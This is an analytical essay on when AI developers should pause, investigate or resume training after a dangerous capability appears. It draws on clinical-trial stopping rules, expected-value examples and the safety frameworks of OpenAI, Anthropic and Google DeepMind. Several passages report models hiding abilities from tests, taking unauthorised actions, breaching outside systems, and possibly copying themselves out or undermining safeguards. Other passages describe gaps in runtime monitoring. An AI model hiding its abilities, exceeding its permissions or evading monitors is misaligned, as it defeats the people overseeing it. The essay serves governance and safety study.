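Waiting for more evidence of a benefit means giving some patients a treatment that is probably worse. If the death rates observed with carvedilol and placebo were right, then for every 100 further patients on placebo, the drug would have prevented between four and five deaths within months. Even if the true reduction was only the 35% that COPERNICUS found, it would have prevented nearly three. Those patients agreed to take part without knowing which treatment was better. It is hard to argue that they also agreed to stay on placebo after the committee had good reason to think the drug was better.

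The usual reply is that a wrong decision to stop also harms patients, and for longer. If the AML12 committee had stopped the trial in 1998, doctors might have spent years giving leukaemia patients a gruelling fifth course of chemotherapy that did not improve survival. The mistake would also have been difficult to correct, because few doctors will randomise patients once they believe in a treatment. Anderson and colleagues suggest that trials of hormone therapy met this kind of resistance because doctors had adopted it before there was reliable evidence.

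This reply is strong for AML12 and ELITE, where the effect was barely credible or barely significant. It is weaker for carvedilol, where related drugs had already shown some benefit, the outcome was death, and the harm from each month of delay could be measured. The committee there was probably right to stop, even though it had seen only 53 deaths and the benefit later proved smaller than it first appeared.

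## Weighing whether to halt, continue or investigate

The carvedilol committee could count deaths and so estimate the harm from each month of delay. A developer with a surprising test result rarely has such figures, but it still has to weigh the possible losses from continuing against those from stopping. Rough numbers help even when nobody trusts them much, because the developer can use them to see which facts would change the decision and are therefore worth finding out.

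### What goes into the decision

The developer has to judge how likely the capability is to be dangerous under the safeguards already in place. Skill at finding security flaws is much less dangerous in a sealed system with ten vetted users than in a public product, so the developer cannot estimate this likelihood from a test score alone. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) add that the risk also depends on how many people would misuse the model, what resources they have and how well society has prepared.

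The size and reversibility of the possible harm both matter. A company can withdraw a faulty product within hours but can't recall a stolen copy of a model. People may also be exposed to harm long before release without having agreed to it, unlike patients in a trial. For example, a model with network access can damage systems whose owners have never heard of the experiment.

The developer weighs these dangers against the value of the capability, including its value to the public, and the loss from delay. That loss is easy to confuse with the capability's full value, but if a model turns out to be safe after a six-week hold, its users lose only six weeks of its benefits.

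Finally, the developer has to ask whether the results of an investigation could change the decision. If they couldn't, the investigation is a waste of time, even if the results would be interesting.

### An illustrative example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Continuing with a newly discovered capability is worth 100 units. If the capability is dangerous and uncontained, the harm is worth −5,000. Halting gives up the capability permanently and is worth 0. An investigation subtracts 10 units, catches 90% of dangerous capabilities and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. After investigating, the developer halts if the capability is flagged and continues otherwise.

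| Course of action | If the capability is safe | If it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | −4,900 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 |
| Investigate, no flag, continue | 90 (happens 80% of the time) | −4,910 (happens 10% of the time) |
| Investigate, flag, halt | −10 (happens 20% of the time) | −10 (happens 90% of the time) |

Let p be the probability that the capability is dangerous. Weighting each outcome by its probability gives the expected value of each choice:

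Continue: 100 − 5,000p

Investigate: 70 − 570p

Halt: 0

Continuing is best when p is below about 0.7%, where the first two lines cross. Investigating is best from there to about 12%, and halting is best above that. Without a test, the developer would continue below 2% and halt above it. At 2%, continuing and halting are both worth 0, while investigating is worth about 59.

A developer who is 99% sure that a capability is safe should still investigate, because the possible loss is 50 times the possible gain.

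### When an investigation is worth its cost

Investigating is worthwhile only when p lies between two limits, because outside them the result would not change the developer's decision. If p is 0.3%, a flag raises the probability of danger to only about 1.3%, because most flags at that level are false alarms. That is still below 2%, so the developer ought to continue anyway. If p is 20%, even a clean result leaves the probability of danger at about 3%, which is too high to justify continuing, so the developer might as well halt without running the test.

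A better test widens the range. Halving the rate of missed dangers, from 10% to 5%, raises the upper limit from 12% to about 22%, while halving the rate of false flags raises it only to 14%. A developer with a week to spend is therefore likely to gain more from stronger elicitation than from a more precise score, at least when the suspected danger is large.

*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) argues that software can accurately predict when an AI agent will fail at its task and still lead to bad decisions about restarting it. An agent that is about to fail may also fail after a restart, with less of its budget left. Even much less accurate predictions can be valuable if they settle a few decisions with large consequences.

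The example also assumes that the developer knows its test catches 90% of dangerous capabilities. In practice that figure is a guess, and the model may be hiding its ability. If the test caught only half, a clean result would be much weaker evidence of safety, and investigating would be worth trying only up to a probability of about 2.8%.

### Adding safeguards instead of halting

A developer can often respond to a flag by restricting access or monitoring the model more closely. Suppose that these safeguards reduce the net benefit by 40 and prevent 90% of the harm. A safe capability then has a net benefit of 60, and a dangerous one causes a net loss of 440 instead of 4,900. The developer can add safeguards after a flag, after a clean result, or both.

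| Probability of danger | Best course |
|---|---|
| Below 0.4% | Continue |
| 0.4% to 2.9% | Investigate, and add safeguards after a flag |
| 2.9% to 6.7% | Investigate, and halt after a flag |
| 6.7% to 41% | Investigate, halt after a flag, and add safeguards even after a clean result |
| Above 41% | Halt |

Safeguards raise the threshold for halting without investigating from 12% to 41%. Most of that change comes from using them after a clean test result. The test misses one dangerous capability in ten, and those misses account for most of the expected loss. Safeguards are therefore worth using even when the test finds nothing, because a rule that adds them only after a flag leaves the missed cases unprotected.

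The halting point depends heavily on how well the safeguards work. If they prevented only half the harm, it would be 13%, barely higher than with no safeguards. Developers therefore need to test safeguards as rigorously as they test capabilities.

Safeguards also take computing power to run. Heath (2026) reported in the newsletter Sources that OpenAI's expanded monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it covered.

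### What a hold costs

Developers can usually pause a run instead of ending it, although the example treats halting as final. Stopping a clinical trial early is hard to reverse, but a developer can resume a paused run from its latest checkpoint or roll back to an earlier one. During the pause, the developer can run hundreds of experiments on an isolated copy of the model, including harmful ones that no ethics committee would allow on a patient.

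These advantages can make a hold the best choice across a wide range of probabilities. Suppose a hold reduces the payoff by 20 and shows with certainty whether the capability is dangerous. The hold is then worth 80 if the capability is safe and −20 if it isn't, for an average of 80 − 100p, where p is the probability of danger. That beats both continuing and the original investigation whenever p is above about 0.4%, and giving up immediately is better only when p is above 80%. Real holds provide less certainty, but even a partial answer can justify a short one.

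The most visible cost of halting a run is idle chips. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, leaving 100,000 chips idle for six weeks would waste about $200 million. A developer can avoid much of this waste by using the chips to serve customers with existing models or to study the safety of the paused model.

Developers can also reassign staff during a delay. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), when Anthropic delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks in late 2026, it moved more than 100 technical employees to projects including alignment, the work of making models behave as intended. How much Anthropic lost by doing this depends on what those employees achieve.

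A lost lead is harder to make up. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the company's training delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage that also puts these companies rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If so, one such pause could use up much of a company's lead. Losing that lead harms people outside the company only if the rival that moves ahead is less careful, and the company is a poor judge of whether it is.

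Investors may be less of an obstacle than developers fear. Heath thought the market would react strongly if a listed company accepted a computing cost like OpenAI's. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose after it announced its delay, less than two weeks after listing. This is weak evidence, because it is a single case and the same announcement covered much else.

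Delay also has a downside for the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that well-built AI systems will be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. For as long as a developer holds back a model that can find security flaws, defenders can't use it to repair them. The developer can reduce this harm by giving only a few trusted defenders access during the hold, provided the restrictions work.

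If halting does more harm than losing the capability, the limits in the example rise. Suppose halting is worth −50 because it delays defences and loses the developer's lead. The developer should then continue below 0.9% and investigate between 0.9% and 18%. The limits change only modestly, even though the assumed harm is large, because the losses from a dangerous capability are much larger.

### Danger during the investigation

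A developer has to elicit a dangerous capability to investigate it. Testers give the model better tools, remove its safeguards and ask it to perform the dangerous task. If the tests need realistic networks, a setup mistake can connect the model to real ones.

Training carries risks of its own. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025), a proposal for a hypothetical US government AI project, lists ways a powerful model could cause a catastrophe before release. Someone could steal it, or it could copy itself to outside computers, manipulate its supervisors, or speed up AI research until they can no longer follow what is happening. Some of these risks remain speculative, but models have already gone beyond their permissions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company paused training of unreleased models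 for several weeks after two incidents, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions.

In the example, suppose a dangerous capability has a one-in-ten chance of causing the full loss during the investigation. The expected value of investigating falls to 70 − 1,020p, and the developer should halt above 7% instead of 12%. Better isolation during tests is therefore worthwhile even if it reveals nothing new. For some dangers, the developer may be able to test parts of the capability separately and never assemble the whole.

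Pausing training doesn't remove the danger from an existing model. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of advancing to a stronger model, which stops during a pause, from the danger of operating the current one, which continues every month. If the developer learns nothing during the pause and then trains at the same speed as before, the pause only adds months of exposure to the current model's danger.

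Gan, an economist, also examines a scenario in which the available computing power keeps growing. At full speed, development takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in a permanent loss of human control over AI. A year-long pause at the start lowers that chance by nearly five percentage points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the early model is fairly safe and the developer later has more computing power to get through the more dangerous stages faster. A year-long pause that starts in about the thirteenth month or later would raise the risk.

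Those figures deserve little weight because they are judgements. Gan took much of the scenario from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals from August 2026. The benefit of an early pause could also disappear if the rapid progress afterwards is especially dangerous. But the distinction between the two dangers does not depend on the numbers. A developer that pauses training should plan what it wants to learn, and should decide separately whether its staff may keep using the latest checkpoint.

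### When the numbers are guesses

Nobody has a record of past unplanned capabilities from which to calculate p. Suppose three experts put it at 0.1%, 0.5% and 40%. Expected value depends only on the average, 13.5%, which is high enough that the developer should halt, although two of the three experts would continue without investigating. The third may be an alarmist, or may be the only one who has read the model's transcripts. The developer should find out why the experts disagree before relying on the average to decide, but the average is a reason to pause the run in the meantime.

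Guesses about the size of the loss are a bigger problem. If the possible loss is 5 million instead of 5,000, the developer should halt whenever p exceeds about 0.014%. The decision then depends on telling 0.01% from 0.02%, which no expert can do reliably. If the assumed loss is large enough, even a far-fetched disaster scenario would justify halting.

Including the dangers of halting does not make the calculation reliable. Amodei considers a general pause in AI development undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. If that would also be a catastrophe, the developer has to compare two enormous losses whose probabilities are tiny and unknown, so it can get almost any answer it wants.

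One alternative is to ignore probabilities and choose the action with the least bad worst outcome. In the example, that always means halting. Investigating has the worst possible outcome, because the developer might pay for the test and still suffer the full loss. Applied consistently, this rule would forbid all AI development, because any training run could conceivably lead to disaster.

Expected value is also calculated for one decision at a time. Continuing when p is 0.5% is the better choice in the example, but a developer that does so 100 times has a 39% chance of at least one disaster. Gains from the other decisions can make up for a bad week at a software company, but not for a loss that ends the company or kills many people, so the developer also needs a limit on its total risk.

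Some regulators are deliberately stricter about large accidents than expected value requires. Koessler and colleagues cite a Dutch nuclear rule under which an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times less likely, rather than the ten times that expected value would require. The Dutch approach seems right for irreversible harms, although somebody must still estimate the probabilities.

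### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on how likely a particular harm may be, whereas a capability threshold does not specify the resulting harm. Koessler and colleagues give examples from aviation and nuclear power. The US aviation regulator limits the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing to one in a billion per hour of flight. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of killing a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

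An operator whose risk falls between those two British limits must reduce it until further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. An AI developer could use two limits in the same way. It would halt the run if the risk exceeded the higher limit, regardless of the benefit, and would investigate and add safeguards if the risk fell between the two.

Setting a risk limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after learning how valuable the capability is, but it also gives the company a reason to underestimate the risk. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different people to estimate each step that leads to harm. For a biological attack, one assessor might estimate the chance of acquiring a pathogen and another the chance of releasing it, and neither would know the overall estimate. That should reduce deliberate bias, though the errors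 in these uncertain estimates multiply when they are combined.

The choice of baseline can create another loophole. A developer may reasonably count only the risk its model adds to what already exists. But if developers include their competitors' expected behaviour in the baseline, each can use the others' recklessness to excuse its own.

Because estimates of AI risk are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out which capabilities would raise risk above that level without further safeguards, and test for them. If a risk estimate exceeded the limit, the company could also notify its board or run more tests, without basing its decision on the estimate alone. This still seems the right way to use such estimates. Published policies have often skipped the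 first step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's framework zero on whether it stated its risk tolerance in numbers, because the framework referred only to "severe harm" without defining it.

The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could limit each company to an existential risk of, for example, 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors. The project calls this enormously high by the standards of aviation. Three companies that each ran that risk would together have about a 40% chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe within 17 months. The project assumes that full-speed development would be more dangerous, at 75%. It also acknowledges that companies would press the assessors for lower estimates.

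### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how industries with dangerous equipment build these arguments, and proposes revising the safety cases that AI researchers have sketched. A safety case for a paused run might include the claims that the model can't reach outside networks, that staff would notice an attempt, and that a stolen checkpoint would be useless without further training. Each claim would need its own evidence, and critics could challenge each one separately.

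The main advantage of a safety case is that the developer has to show why continuing is safe. Under a capability threshold, the developer can often continue if tests find no danger. A safety case would also require the developer to explain why those tests would have found the danger if it existed. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) argues that nobody can properly justify deploying a model, or not deploying it, without enough understanding of the system and its setting.

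That standard is demanding for a model whose abilities surprised its developers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes methods for AI safety cases as nascent, with little guidance on how to include the results of risk analysis. It also leaves open whether they suit a technology that changes so fast. A long, polished document may also persuade people who would have doubted a single number. Safety cases look most useful for narrow claims, such as that one checkpoint may run for two weeks inside one sealed system.

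### Precautionary defaults

A stopping rule needs a default in case evidence is still missing when a decision is due. A precautionary default keeps the activity on hold until somebody shows that it is safe enough, while a permissive default lets it go ahead unless somebody shows that it is dangerous.

The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that a proposed framework for governing AI would require a government body called CAISI to evaluate each model before release, but would let the developer release it anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute points out that the requirement would be only as strong as CAISI's staffing and tools. A developer could create the same problem internally by giving its safety team five days for a test that takes ten.

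A precautionary default removes the reward for slow or weak testing, but it could let a vague suspicion hold up useful work indefinitely. A hold should therefore require specific evidence, such as a test score or an incident, and cover only the activity that the evidence concerns. Precaution makes the most sense when the harm would be irreversible and the delay can be made up later.

Suppose a developer puts the probability of danger at 3% in the original example. Expected value favours investigating, and a fixed limit of 1% would also rule out continuing the run for now. A clean result would lower the probability to about 0.4%, low enough to continue under either rule. To make a safety case, the developer would also have to defend the assumption that its test catches 90% of dangerous capabilities. If the test was unfinished when the decision was due, a precautionary default would keep the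 run on hold.

### When to resume

A date alone is a poor condition for resuming. Anthropic plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later ones, according to Lotz. The wait guarantees time for tests but not good results. By contrast, Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that Amodei could extend the delay to the company's next model if progress on safety and security was unsatisfactory by January.

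The developer should write down its conditions for resuming as soon as the hold begins, before pressure builds. It needs to establish how strong the capability is under good elicitation and which checkpoints and products contain it. A full explanation of why the capability emerged would be even better, but may not be possible. Without one, the developer should assume that the capability will keep growing when training resumes, and choose safeguards that would work for a stronger model than the one it tested. People who did not build those safeguards should then try to defeat them with the model itself.

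Resuming should require stronger evidence than the absence of the original alarm. If the developer in the example stopped because it put the probability of danger at 15%, one investigation that finds no danger would lower that to 2.2%, still slightly too high for continuing to be worth more than halting. A second, independent investigation with the same result would lower it to about 0.3%. To be independent, the second should use a different team or method.

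Stopping a run should also be easier than restarting it. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that any member of the technical staff could halt training immediately, and that longer halts would need approval from increasingly senior people. To resume, the technical team would present a board with a safety case that includes an emergency plan for new dangers. A worried or malicious employee could abuse the power to stop, but a halt does little damage if senior staff review it within an hour. An unjustified restart could do much more damage, and the people most eager to restart often have the most to gain from it.

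A developer can resume a paused run in stages. Shevlane and colleagues recommend increasing a model's exposure to the outside world gradually as evidence of its safety grows, and the same approach can work for training. The developer might first resume on a small scale inside a sealed system, with more frequent tests and a new threshold for pausing again. It could then expand the run and restore staff access in separate steps, each with its own conditions.

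Every hold needs a review date, and should continue if the reviewers can't reach a decision. At each review, they should ask what evidence they still expect and whether it could change their minds. If the conditions for resuming remain unmet and no planned test could change that, the developer should abandon the run and decide whether its checkpoints are still useful enough to justify the risk of theft.

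## What developers' own rules and the law require

Parts of this procedure already appear in the safety frameworks that the leading developers each publish. These policies set capability thresholds, describe the safeguards required at each one, and name the people who decide. Developers wrote them mainly for releases, so the provisions for models still in training are fewer and vaguer. A company can also rewrite its framework whenever it likes, as Anthropic did in February 2026 and OpenAI promised to do six months later.

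### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which means a model's ability to speed up AI research. It deals only with severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. A High capability would make an existing route to such harm much easier, and OpenAI promises strong safeguards before it releases a model at that level. A Critical capability would create a new route to such harm, and OpenAI promises safeguards during development too, even for a model it never intends to release.

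In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws and build working attacks on many well-protected systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such targets from a general instruction. In self-improvement, one sign of Critical capability is a research agent better than human scientists. The other is that a model has produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. OpenAI calls the second sign a lagging indicator, and it would come too late to stop the run that produced the model, though the first could come earlier.

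OpenAI's framework requires the company to halt further development when a model reaches a Critical capability in any of the three areas. The halt lasts only until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, so the company can end it by writing that standard, although it must then also have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but the 2025 text was still current when OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity.

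OpenAI's framework sets no timetable for tests during training. Before release, OpenAI runs a set of automated tests on every covered model. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI tests an earlier checkpoint if its forecasts suggest that the model could cause severe harm before release. Early testing therefore depends on forecasts, and recent published forecasts of cyber skill have been much too low.

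Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. The group can find that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or testing by outside experts. Following a quick alarm with a slower check is sensible. The group then makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a deputy decides. They also appoint the group's members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for its advice. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the full board can reverse it.

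To resume work on a Critical model, OpenAI needs evidence that its safeguards are good enough. A second report lists the ways the harm could happen, the safeguard against each, and how well it works. The Safety Advisory Group then judges whether the remaining risk is small enough, but the framework doesn't specify how confident its members must be. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticised this omission in 2025 and concluded that the document was not much of a commitment. The group must also try to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as possible, which may favour a narrow hold over a broad one.

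In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* links the decision to Astra and to another unreleased model's breach of systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not published the new version by early December. It is also unclear who is now responsible for the work. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but the company disputes this, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

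OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration and is still working on a framework to make the practice a rule. Such a rule would change the default from continuing a run to pausing it until the developer produces the documentation.

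### When a rival releases a risky model

OpenAI reserves the right to lower its requirements if a rival develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

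The reasoning behind the clause is that safeguards on one model achieve less once criminals can get the same help from another. This is plausible for misuse after release, but much less convincing for a model still in training, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to escape or cause damage. Yet the clause covers Critical as well as High capabilities, so OpenAI could apparently use it to relax safeguards during development.

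The conditions are stricter than a general appeal to competition because they require an actual model and a public admission. But OpenAI judges for itself whether they hold, and being safer than the least careful developer is a weak requirement. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it assesses the risk of a release, and the framework does not require OpenAI to announce this.

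### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain the firmest promise to stop training. The second version set a required standard of security or safeguards for each capability threshold. If a model in training needed a security standard Anthropic had not yet met, the company had to pause training until it met that standard.

Version 3 withdrew this promise. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* summarises Anthropic's argument that the world becomes less safe if one developer stops while its rivals continue. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps a narrower commitment to delay development when Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.

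The argument is strongest against a long, open-ended pause, which could give the lead to a less careful company. A pause of two or three weeks to repair a sealed test system would use up little of a lead, so the argument against it is weak. An exception for short, specific holds could have kept most of the old rule. The new commitment is also weakest when the race is closest, which is when a developer is most tempted to skip a safeguard. Anthropic can still pause voluntarily, and its delay to pre-training in late 2026 shows that it sometimes will, but outsiders can no longer predict from the policy when it will.

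Anthropic now publishes regular Risk Reports on its models instead of using automatic triggers. If it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must also publish an explanation of how the new model changes the analysis. The Claude Mythos Preview system card contains the first such explanation. Anthropic judged the risk of the model helping to produce known chemical or biological weapons to be very low but not negligible. It judged the risk from novel weapons to be low, with substantial uncertainty, and the risk from misaligned behaviour to be very low but higher than for earlier models.

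The fourth area is automated research, where the policy still has a threshold, which is crossed when AI compresses two years of progress into one. Anthropic attributed the unusually fast gains to other causes, so it concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. It was less confident in this conclusion than for any previous model.

This resembles the freedom from fixed rules that Wheatley and Clayton wanted for monitoring committees. But a trial committee has members from outside the sponsor and must explain any decision to ignore its written boundary, whereas Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer judge their own company's model. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a 2025 comparison, high-risk cases go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which selects some of Anthropic's directors.

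### Google DeepMind's early warnings

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers several kinds of weapon, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research, and models that might undermine human control. The company sets an alert threshold for its tests below the level of ability that concerns it, so the alert should trigger when a model has not reached that level but might do so before the next round of tests.

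This margin works well for abilities that grow between evaluations, if the developer tests often enough. It would have given little warning in the RL experiments where performance jumped from near zero.

An alert leads to a response plan, which may put development on hold until adequate safeguards are ready, though the framework doesn't require a hold. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, "appropriate corporate governance bodies" must approve the plan, and the framework names three councils as examples. A researcher who sees an alert could not learn from that wording which council to call or whether training should continue until it meets.

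### How sure a developer must be

The three companies answer the basic questions differently.

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which capabilities are listed? | Biological and chemical, cyber, AI self-improvement | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, misaligned models, automated research | Weapons, cyber, manipulation, AI research, loss of human control |
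| What triggers action during training? | A Critical capability, reached or forecast | No finding that automatically stops a run | An alert threshold on a test |
| What is the standard of proof? | "Reached" for the written threshold, "cannot rule out" for Astra in August 2026 | An overall judgement of catastrophic risk | The model may soon reach the level of concern |
| Who recommends? | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who prepare the risk assessment | Staff who prepare the response plan |
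| Who decides? | Chief executive or a deputy, subject to the board | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | One or more company councils |
| What permits resuming? | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | No general condition for ending a hold | Adequate safeguards, if the plan imposed a hold |

The standard of proof can matter more than the threshold. The invented test from the previous section catches 90% of dangerous capabilities and wrongly flags 20% of safe ones. If a developer puts the chance of a dangerous capability at 10% before the test, a flag raises it to 33%. A developer who acts only when a model has probably reached the threshold would then continue training, while one who acts whenever it cannot rule the capability out would stop or at least restrict the run.

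On 7 August 2026 OpenAI used the second standard for Astra, tightening security and pausing some work before it had a firm answer. The framework partly supports this, because it calls for extra safeguards on models that OpenAI forecasts will reach the Critical level. Anthropic had reasoned similarly in May 2025, when it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 although it had not established that the model needed them.

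The standard "cannot rule out" suits a temporary hold, because a mistaken hold wastes only days. But it needs a definition, since nobody can rule out a capability completely. A usable definition would name the tests, the minimum effort to elicit the capability, and the score below which the developer considers it ruled out. Otherwise, a company can declare a capability ruled out after a weak test, or leave a harmless model on hold because of one employee's speculation.

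Anthropic judged that its model was below the threshold for automated research, but with less confidence than ever before. If its policy had required it to rule the capability out, that drop in confidence would itself have been a reason to act. Because the policy called for an overall judgement instead, Anthropic could record the doubt, promise to keep monitoring and proceed.

### Thirty minutes to clear an alert

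OpenAI's clearest stopping rule is in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), not in its Preparedness Framework. The rule applies to models while they are running.

Small detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the model's reasoning, its use of tools and the full sequence of events. The investigators look for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive actions and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting such activity.

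If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams with a top-priority alert. A second 30-minute period then begins. If the teams cannot determine conclusively by its end that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This rule sets the trigger, the people involved, the deadline and the action in advance, whereas most rules in safety frameworks leave the developer to decide what to do about a finding. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. If the evidence is still unclear after half an hour, the activity stops without anyone having to prove that the model is dangerous or ask the chief executive for permission.

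Such a rule is only useful if somebody can stop the model quickly. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The output also stops if the system fails, which is the right default. Even when all the targets are met, a model could act for up to about an hour between the first detection and the halt. Although an hour is quick for a committee, it is a long time for a model to be attacking a network, so the sealed environment has to contain the model until the halt.

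The disruption from false alarms should be tolerable. If one unclear alert a week stopped a run for two hours, the run would lose slightly over 1% of its time, plus whatever effort it takes to restart. OpenAI has not published how often such alerts occur. If they came ten times a day, staff would be under pressure to clear them without looking closely.

The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that a run stops if staff cannot clear an alert in time. OpenAI says only that it "expects" the teams to pause the activity in its current implementation. OpenAI does not specify what happens if the three teams disagree, who may resume the run, or what evidence they need. Under this rule, a developer could pause a run within half an hour and restart it ten minutes later with one manager's approval.

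The rule covers all RL training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, it covers every use with tools. Previously, OpenAI concentrated on the much smaller set of runs it considered riskiest. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that nobody was monitoring the model involved in the breach, because OpenAI had underestimated what it could do. With a cut-off based on capability, OpenAI could make the same mistake with a smaller model that turns out to be stronger than expected. Applying the rule to every run with network access would be safer, though more expensive.

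The rule also responds only to a model's conduct, so a model that became able to design a dangerous pathogen but never crossed a security boundary would not set off an alert. Capability evaluations must still detect that ability, and they run on a timetable of days or weeks.

### Abilities on no list

Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release largely because of the model's cyber skill, and notes that the requirements of its policy were not the reason. The system card assesses four areas of catastrophic risk under the policy, and cyberattack is not among them. The company relied on its own judgement instead, but a company under more commercial pressure could have released the same model without breaking such a policy.

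OpenAI adds a capability to those it fully tracks if it could plausibly cause severe harm, if tests can measure it, and if the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The measurement requirement is awkward for unplanned capabilities, because a capability can be dangerous as soon as it is discovered, while a good test may take months to build.

Under OpenAI's framework, capabilities that do not yet qualify for tracking can go on a second list, for research. The list includes a model's ability to sandbag, undermine safeguards, act alone over long periods, and copy itself and survive without human help. Some of these already trigger requirements. For example, if testers find that a model can undermine safeguards, and it also has a High or Critical capability in a tracked area, OpenAI must show that its safeguards would still work. The framework also covers small updates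 to existing models that bring an unexpectedly large gain in capability.

The Safety Advisory Group must review any change to the lists, and OpenAI's leadership must decide on it. OpenAI promises to review the framework at least once a year and has a fast track for urgent risks. The fast track better suits a surprise during a run. It speeds up the advisory group's report, but it sets no deadline and doesn't require a hold while the group deliberates.

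Developers also disagree about which capabilities belong on a list. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list because it said persuasion did not meet its definition of severe harm and other company rules could deal with it. Five months later Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework. Both positions are defensible, but the same test result could now trigger a formal response at one company and none at the other.

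Besides adding to its list, a developer could require a review of any large, unexplained change in a model's scores or behaviour, much as trial committees compare a wide range of side effects. The relevant activity would stay on hold until reviewers had identified the ability and decided whether an existing threshold covered it. None of the three frameworks clearly requires this.

### How twelve frameworks scored

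The weakness is common across the industry. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 study by SaferAI, scored twelve companies' policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company, the study gives a score on every criterion, with relevant quotations, the reasoning behind the score and a suggested improvement.

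Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. The researchers also calculated what a company would score if it adopted the best existing practice on every criterion.

| Part of the assessment | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
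| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Under the study's standard for halting, a developer should specify the safeguards for each level of risk and commit to pausing development or deployment for as long as it cannot achieve them. The researchers treat this as part of analysing and evaluating risks, where even the best existing practices combined reach only 39%. Most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing, and leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Most also score close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks, the provision needed for an unplanned capability.

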